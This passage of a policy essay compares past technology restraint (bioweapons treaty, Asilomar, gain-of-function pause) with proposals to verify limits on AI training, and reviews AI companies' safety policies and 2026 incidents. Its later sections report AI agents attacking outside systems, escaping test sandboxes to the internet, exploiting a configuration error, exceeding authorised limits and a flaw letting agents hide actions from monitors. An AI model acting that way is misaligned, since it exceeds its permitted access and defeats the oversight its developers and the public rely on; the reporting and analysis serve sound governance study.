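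There are also signs that vigilance fell. In 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk leak, Britain handed its main military microbiology laboratory to the civilian health service and kept only a small defence unit. Some Western analysts considered biological weapons nearly useless and doubted that the Soviet Union would invest heavily in them. However, that low opinion of the weapons was older than the convention and was one reason governments agreed to it without inspections. It also explains much of the inattention that followed, so the treaty itself may have added little complacency.

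The lack of verification explains more. Soviet leaders gave up almost nothing by signing, because nobody had the right to inspect their laboratories. Inspections would have forced them to weigh the risk of exposure and made such a large programme harder to keep secret.

Yet inspectors might not have been enough. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after Pasechnik had told their governments what to look for. The hosts removed evidence beforehand, then restricted access and lied during the visit. The experts left convinced that the programme was real but without proof, partly because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. To catch a determined cheat, inspectors would probably have needed informers and the right to return.

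The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, so the ban did not create the programme. Alibek said he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American programme. If the two countries were in a trust game, inspections could also have helped by showing Soviet leaders that the United States had stopped.

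The convention still had some value. Britain and the United States could accuse Mikhail Gorbachev of breaking a promise when they confronted him in 1990. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. But Russia never opened its military laboratories to outsiders, and American officials have said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme. About 190 countries now belong to the convention, and none openly claims a right to biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the trade secrets of American biotechnology companies.

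### Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes that cause cancer. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments and postponed the most dangerous ones. The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its funding.

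Biologists largely respected the pause, which lasted about seven months. Few laboratories could do the work, and any scientist who broke the pause would have revealed it by publishing the results.

Restraint became harder once money was at stake. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing to clone the insulin gene and used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. They later destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The NIH rules did not bind private companies, though the biotechnology company Genentech said it followed them. In 1978 Genentech won the race to make human insulin in bacteria, using a chemically made gene that avoided the strictest rules.

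There is little sign that the rules made biologists careless. The NIH began to relax them in the late 1970s because the accidents that Berg's group feared had not happened, which was a reasonable response to the evidence. But Asilomar's organisers had kept biological warfare off the agenda, so participants could have followed all of the meeting's recommendations and still missed the largest deliberate misuse of their field, the Soviet Biopreparat programme. The Soviet government was building Biopreparat to exploit the same techniques while Soviet scientists attended the meeting.

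### The pause on gain-of-function research

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible, which biologists call gain-of-function research.

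The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and officials later allowed roughly half of them to continue. The government could enforce the pause by withholding grants, but could only ask researchers with private or foreign money to stop.

The pause's effect also depended on which research it covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that it didn't cover work on bat coronaviruses by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In a later experiment under the same grant, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original one, and the NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. Nobody has shown that this research caused COVID-19, but the dispute shows that a project can satisfy the officials who enforce a pause and still worry many scientists.

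The government used the pause to study the risks, then lifted it in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the most dangerous projects. Only a handful of projects went through that review over the next few years, and critics complained that it defined those projects too narrowly. This resembles the complacency of mistaking compliance with a rule for safety, because the review could reassure people about research it never examined. Any such complacency had ended by May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

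### The cases compared

| | Who had to comply | What others could check | Did rivals continue? | Did vigilance fall? | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | Nobody, because countries never agreed to it | Nothing, though the plan would have put mines and plants under international control | Yes, both superpowers | No limit existed, but the United States still misjudged Soviet progress | Nothing lasting |
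| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Member states | Very little | The Soviet Union did, after the United States had stopped | Partly. Governments suspected cheating but missed its scale | A ban that most countries appear to respect |
| **Asilomar** | Scientists by choice, then those with NIH funding | Published results and laboratories that relied on grants | Few did during the pause. Companies later worked outside the NIH rules | Little sign of it in laboratories, but the meeting ignored weapons | A short pause and safety rules that the NIH could loosen |
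| **Gain-of-function pause** | Researchers with US federal funding | Grant applications and progress reports | Private and foreign laboratories could | Possibly, where people trusted a narrow definition | Some projects stopped, and a new review began |

### What carries over to AI

The Baruch Plan most resembles an agreement on AGI in its politics. Two rival powers dominated, one was ahead, and each feared that the other would gain a decisive weapon. The leader wanted controls in place before it gave up its advantage, but its rival wanted it to give up the advantage first. Salib expects China to object to an AI deal in much the same way. But governments ran both atomic programmes, and bombs had no large commercial market. A limit on AGI would also have to bind private companies that hope to earn huge sums from the technology.

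Biological weapons are a closer match for the technical problem, because civilian and military work look much alike. American officials noticed some of the plants in the Soviet Biopreparat programme but could not establish what went on inside, which is a reason to doubt Katzke and Futerman's hope that a large project would be hard to hide. Whether inspectors could do better with chips and data centres is a separate technical question.

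But the convention is a poor guide to what countries would give up. Nixon renounced a weapon that his government thought it did not need. Carl Shulman, replying to Sharpe, points out that a country can reduce its nuclear arsenal as a gesture of goodwill and still deter an attack. He thinks the United States would lose far more by letting rivals catch up in AI. Governments that regard AGI as decisive would have a stronger motive to cheat than Soviet leaders had. They would also be less likely to assume that a rival had lost interest, which was the main reason the West became less watchful in the 1970s.

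Asilomar worked among a small number of academic biologists with almost nothing to sell. AI also has few frontier companies, which should make an agreement easier, but they already compete for customers and investment, a pressure that biologists did not face until the race for insulin. Biologists could also test their fears in secure laboratories and relax the rules when nothing went wrong. AI developers can similarly learn from small failures, but a system that behaves well while it is weak may not do so once it is powerful enough to escape control.

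The American government could pause gain-of-function research because it funded the work. Private investors fund most frontier AI, so withholding grants would achieve little. A government would need another means of control, such as requiring a licence to train large models. Officials would still have to decide which AI projects a limit covered, and the public might assume that somebody had checked the rest.

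## Whether limits on AI development can be verified and enforced

To enforce a limit on AI, a government or international body needs something to measure and the right to measure it. The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. AI development is easier to monitor than biology in one respect, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But an inspector who finds the chips still has to find out what they are being used for.

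### Four things to limit

The most common proposal is to limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time. An outsider who knows how many chips a data centre holds can work out the most computation it could have done, but needs records, sensors or a visit to find out what it actually did.

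A government could instead limit how many chips anyone may hold, or require owners to keep them where inspectors can count them. Large clusters also draw a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can detect. However, the chips that serve a company's customers can often train models too, so inspectors could work out from a count how much training an owner is capable of, but not whether any is happening.

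A limit on capabilities, such as the ability to design a biological weapon, would address people's fears most directly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification lists three goals: tracking chips, checking that they are not doing large-scale training, and certifying the results of capability tests. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. By the time a dangerous model fails a test, it already exists and somebody may have copied it.

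Lastly, governments could restrict research into better ways of training AI. Thermal imaging can't detect new ideas, so governments would have to rely on interviews, employment records and whistleblowers to find violations.

### A draft treaty

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit whose governance researchers want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published the full text of a treaty that would do this. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. It sets two main thresholds for training a new model:

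- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, after checking that the code uses only permitted methods.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

The ban would start at about a third of the compute that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

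Countries would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and keep using them to run existing AI models. An international technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards.

This table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach the banned level at half its top speed, and how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find:

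| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

A cluster of 1,000 chips might therefore escape notice and break the ban in under two weeks. It would draw only about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, compared with 70 megawatts for 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least 100 of these 1,000-chip clusters.

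A developer could break the ban and still be far from building a superintelligence, though. A training run 1,000 times the limit would take those 1,000 chips 32 years, while 100,000 chips could do it in four months. With today's methods, winning a race would take a large cluster, and large clusters are the easiest to find.

Inside declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work operators reported. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

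A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors could visit suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. Punishments would start with closer monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of cheating could sabotage or bomb the project, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. The treaty thus relies on much the same threat as Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence by sabotage, with agreed rules about when to carry it out. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to accept an attack on its own data centres because a treaty allowed it.

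A more basic weakness is that each short-notice inspection would need the consent of an executive council whose first two members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could veto complaints about germ weapons. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their spies and satellites, but the treaty could restrain them only while both wanted it to.

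Scher and colleagues believed that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but accepted that the political will did not exist. They focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research much, but a year later Amodei reported that AI was doing so. Inspectors might now also have to monitor what people use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder than monitoring training.

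### What inspectors could do now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups verification methods by whether they operate on the chip, operate elsewhere in the data centre, or rely on people. The methods that rely on people need the least new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Governments can already study satellite images, electricity use and chip sales, and protect whistleblowers.

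Catching a determined government is harder. The same survey cites work by Miles Brundage and colleagues on a much higher level of assurance, which combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. They consider it not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Engineers are still developing verification equipment that sits outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could later check an operator's claims. The design is schematic, and someone else would have to judge whether the recorded work was legal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a laboratory test that used the electric current flowing into one NVIDIA H200 chip to look for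 training sessions hidden inside what was supposed to be ordinary service to users. The test is a sensible start, but a state could deliberately shape the power use of thousands of chips to mislead inspectors.

Chips that report on their own use are further away. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable state that fears being caught. They knew of no significant progress in the year after the estimate was published. Retrofitting existing chips might take another year or two.

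The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful about equipment, even though it makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme involves installing special-purpose hardware in data centres and building another data centre that all sides have verified. MIRI's treaty would start sooner by using resident inspectors and switching off whatever they could not check. Governments that want a limit soon would therefore have to choose between accepting intrusive inspections and leaving many chips idle.

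Waiting for better monitoring tools could make an agreement harder to verify if AI improves faster than the tools do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build verification systems that can resist highly capable AI.

Governments would also need to pay for far more staff. The American agency that enforces chip export controls was struggling in July 2026 to carry out its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). A treaty would add checks on domestic chips, foreign data centres and training runs.

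### The arms-control "dead zone"

Inspectors need a country's permission to enter, however well funded they are. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control depends mostly on two features of a technology: whether outsiders can tell its civilian uses from its military ones, and how widely it has spread through the economy and armed forces. Nuclear power is confined to a few special facilities, so an inspector who visits a reactor learns little about the country's other weapons. AI is spreading into almost everything, so an inspection could reveal much more. Its uses can also be hard to tell apart, because the same model may manage deliveries or direct drones.

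Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone, where checking compliance means exposing secrets. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. A government would rather compete than reveal that much, even if both sides would gain from restraint.

A limit on training compute avoids part of this problem. It applies regardless of a model's purpose, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a training run was military or civilian. They would still learn how much computing power a country could mobilise and where it is. MIRI's proposed treaty would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as intelligence agencies' facilities, but a government planning to cheat would probably do so at those sites.

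Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable rather than try to control AI itself. It could, for example, require digital watermarks, separate hardware or isolated networks. Outsiders would have to follow the same rules to obtain advanced military AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of markets. American chemical firms had a similar reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, since staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.

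The cartel might make AI weapons easier to monitor, but it would not contain AGI, because a company could build AGI as a civilian product without breaking any rules. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that the cartel would work only if cheating brought small or short-lived advantages and the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. If the first-mover advantage is as large as many racers believe, governments would most want protection, but the cartel would fail.

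They also say that AI has no choke points, meaning stages of production that a few suppliers control, and cite DeepSeek's success despite American limits on chip sales. Scher and colleagues describe a very narrow supply chain:

- NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips.
- TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.
- Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that these processors require.
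- Two or three companies dominate the special memory.

DeepSeek's success shows that a developer can do a lot with restricted access to chips, but it doesn't show that inspectors couldn't count those chips. The concentrated supply chain is stronger evidence on that question, because it makes new chips easier to track. It helps much less with chips that people have already bought or smuggled, and it will help less with new ones as China builds its own supply chain.

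Better sensors would not necessarily make governments more willing to be inspected. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that AI could combine harmless-looking records of when chips were in use with satellite images and hiring data to work out a laboratory's schedule. Fearing this, the inspected country would hand over less data. Its rival would then be less sure that the country was complying and would ask for more. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a country is complying, and that let the inspected country check what they have revealed. Researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could reduce them against a hostile state.

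Governments also have to decide how much doubt to accept, which no sensor can settle for them. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Later that year they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. An AI treaty could similarly cover giant data centres and leave out the smaller or secret sites that are hardest to check.

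### How a fixed cap wears out

Even if the two governments agreed on a cap and everyone obeyed it, AI could still improve, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer can do as much with a fixed amount of compute as it could at the start with 27 times as much (3 × 3 × 3). At six times a year, the figure is 216.

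Applied to the treaty's thresholds, the two rates give these results after three years:

| | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| What a run of 10²⁴ operations is worth at the original efficiency | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Cap needed to keep capability where it was | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| Time 16 H100s need to match a run at the original cap | 27 days | 3 days |

At the faster rate, even training that needed no permission under the original treaty could produce models more capable than the ban was meant to allow. The number of chips inspectors could safely ignore would also shrink. At a rate of three times a year, it would fall from the equivalent of 16 H100s to less than one after three years.

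Scher and colleagues take the lower rate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who used results from language models released between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That range implies an annual gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times, so a sixfold annual gain, just above the range, is a pessimistic case. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

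These figures come from a period when nobody was restricting research. A compute cap alone might slow progress a little, because researchers need chips to test new methods and some methods show their benefits only at large scale. MIRI's proposed treaty goes further and would ban work on more efficient general-purpose training and better AI chips. MIRI thinks this is possible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most would probably obey the law, and a secret project would struggle to recruit, publish or run large experiments. If the ban made algorithms take twice as long to improve, they would make the cap 27 times looser in six years instead of three.

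But a ban on research is also the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might work unnoticed on a different approach to AI. Existing AI models might do some of the research. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which Daley notes can add new capabilities without a new training run.

A fixed cap would encourage people to mistake compliance for safety. To prevent this, MIRI's treaty would have the technical body test models trained below the cap and recommend lower thresholds as those models become more capable. In an emergency, the head of that body could lower a threshold immediately, but only for 30 days. Keeping it lower after that would require the agreement of both the United States and China. If either refused, the old cap would return and continue to allow increasingly capable models.

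### Models that anyone can download

A treaty would also come too late for models that are already public. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which lets anyone run and modify the model. No government can recall every copy after that. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models, many of them open-weight, had been trained using more than 10²⁴ operations.

MIRI's treaty would therefore limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. This rule has a gap because an owner could keep sixteen H100s without monitoring, and they would reach that limit in about 73 days.

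How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Chinese developers released most of the strongest open-weight models in 2026, so the gap is probably roughly the same as the lag for Chinese models, which is up to nine months and varies by skill.

If a limit bound only the leading American companies, open-weight developers might reach the same level in less than a year, although they would probably slow down once they had no leader to learn from. A limit on a dangerous capability would have to take effect before any frontier model had that capability. If governments waited until a model caused harm, they might have only months before anyone could download a similar one.

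### Which limits could last

A ban on the largest training runs is the easiest limit to enforce. Inspectors could start checking it with existing methods if the United States and China let them in and the places that make chips and chipmaking machines cooperated. If the cap never changed, the effective size of the largest allowed run would grow tenfold in about two years at the slower rate of progress, or 15 months at the faster one. If the cap were lowered regularly and people mostly obeyed a research ban, the cap might remain effective for much longer, but nobody can say how much longer because no country has tried to slow this kind of research.

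A register of chips would stay useful longer than any particular cap, because inspectors could keep using it as thresholds changed. It would lose its value once small clusters or ordinary computers could train dangerous models. Capability tests are easier to arrange, since a government can require them of its own companies, but they cannot reveal an undeclared foreign project.

Getting governments to consent to inspections is a bigger obstacle than counting chips. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any agreement to limit AI development and stress how much AI could add to a state's power. A government that shares their view will not open its data centres to inspectors, however discreet they are.

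Daley considers a smaller bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping capability. Each would get some warning of what the other was building. A leader that expected a lasting monopoly would refuse, but rivals who thought any lead would be brief might accept. Such an agreement would not stop AGI, so it would give neither government much reason to think the danger had passed. It would also let both test the inspections that a stricter limit would need.

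## What AI companies did under safety commitments and rivalry

No treaty limits AI development, so restraint by AI companies has depended on their own promises, their accidents and outside pressure. The companies have published policies on how they would respond to a careless rival. A series of accidents starting in July 2026 tested those policies.

### The six-month pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could check, and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They were asking for a rule that would apply to every company, and no leading company accepted it.

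Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI had only recently finished a very large model and was selling it, so his statement was not clear evidence of restraint. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later claimed was better than GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company the same month.

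None of the models released in those six months was clearly better than GPT-4. Google was training a stronger model at the time, but anyone who watched only product launches could have concluded that the industry had paused.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It has "Critical" capability if it opens a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical ones need them during development too.

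A competitor's behaviour can lower these requirements. If another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, and it may then go ahead only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledges the change publicly
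- stays more protective than the competitor and shares information to back up that claim

OpenAI's reason is that a careless competitor would already have raised the danger for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents less harm. The argument is much weaker for AI that escapes control, because a rival's recklessness does not reduce the harm done when OpenAI's own agents break into somebody's computers.

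Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The third condition limits a race to the bottom, but it also makes the least careful competitor the reference point. OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only systems that a competitor releases. The full framework also covers systems that a competitor has developed but kept private, which would be much harder to confirm.

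A rival could also influence OpenAI without anyone invoking the clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether ordinary safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can act without the group.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated a public commitment from the company's first policy, in September 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level of danger.

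Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

In an accompanying statement, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone build a weapon. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards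 were beyond any single company, since RAND had judged that protection against the most capable states' top-priority cyber operations was not yet possible. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. The promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

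| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
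| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out a close rival with poor safeguards, the situation people usually mean by a race. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless, or if strong evidence about any competitor is lacking. In April 2026 the company clarified that it might pause in other cases too. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits it only to "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

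The written policies of OpenAI and Anthropic make each company's caution depend on its rivals' caution, as in a trust game. OpenAI allows itself to be less careful if a rival is careless, and Anthropic promises to be more careful if its rivals are too. Each therefore needs to know how careful the others are. However, neither has shown that pausing while its rivals continue would make the world more dangerous. In Gan's model, restraint by one company made a catastrophe less likely even though its rivals kept racing. Anthropic's argument holds only if its rivals would respond more dangerously than those in the model, or if its safety work at the frontier outweighs the danger it adds.

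The earlier pledge did have some effect. To comply with it, Anthropic developed better filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, and switched on a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. The company reports that it did this without undue burden, and that it rewrote the policy, dropping the pledge, before reaching the levels at which compliance might have become impossible.

Anthropic also claims to have started a "race to the top", noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy. OpenAI lends this claim some support by acknowledging in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria. So companies do copy one another's safety practices, at least when the burden is small.

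### Accidents and pauses in the summer of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In both cases, the isolation meant to keep the tests away from the outside world had failed.

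On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cyberattack ability. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until each project passed a review. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

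OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model, and two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers.

This was the first real test of the Critical rule. In 2025, OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. It halted only part of the work on Astra, since some training already met its new standards. The rule clearly slowed OpenAI down, but the company wrote the standard, judged for itself when it had met it, and began the release less than four weeks after its first warning.

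Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. The pause applied to certain kinds of training, so Anthropic could still release a model it had already finished.

### The replies to Amodei

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected new guardrails.

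Altman and Amodei had both agreed to a measure that would help rivals check on each other, but neither had set a limit on how fast his own company would develop AI. Agreeing to the measure is a sensible first step toward building trust, but it is also easy, and a company that never meant to slow down could make the same offer.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI gave up the income from a new product but could still sell GPT-6 Astra.

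### The White House Accord

The next day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to hack into other systems
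- an internal team to check that the monitoring works and to fix any faults
- an outside auditor to assess the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board to read the audit reports and make sure that repairs happen

The companies also promised to meet regularly and set safety standards. Nobody can enforce these promises. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the Accord legal force.

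The choice of auditor is a weak point, because each company hires and pays its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

On 3 December the signatories and the White House agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. It will also aim to have its board committee meet by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Because the standards will be internal, two companies could both pass while meeting very different requirements. The Accord does not limit how fast a company develops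 AI.

### Since October

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, it had tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and blocked internet access. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

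On 22 October, the outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a review from earlier in the year that also found weaknesses at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed everything that affected the safeguards on its live systems, but they had not checked the repairs.

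In November, shortly before Anthropic went public, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays that report, along with criticism from the Future of Life Institute, which accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build itself.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next generation of models by at least six weeks, moving pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company is using the time to protect its models better against theft and to raise its standards for how they behave, and that it has moved dozens of people from building models to security and monitoring. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and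 no accident or specific concern had prompted it. He may extend it if he is not satisfied in January.

Anthropic's shares rose by 8% that day. Investors evidently did not panic, though the price also reflected other news, including the policy proposals Amodei published at the same time. Anthropic also had the best public model when it announced the delay, which fits Roussel and colleagues' prediction that a state with a clear lead can risk pausing first. Shareholders might react very differently to a delay by a company that was struggling to keep up.

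### What rivals did after each pause

If the race worked as Anthropic feared in February, its rivals should have rushed ahead whenever one company held back. This is what they did in the weeks that followed:

| Act of restraint | What competitors did next |
|---|---|
| OpenAI announced its first training pause, 18 August | DeepSeek released an experimental V4 Flash (21 August). Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own (31 August), then released Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September). Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September) |
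| Anthropic disclosed its pause, 31 August | Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
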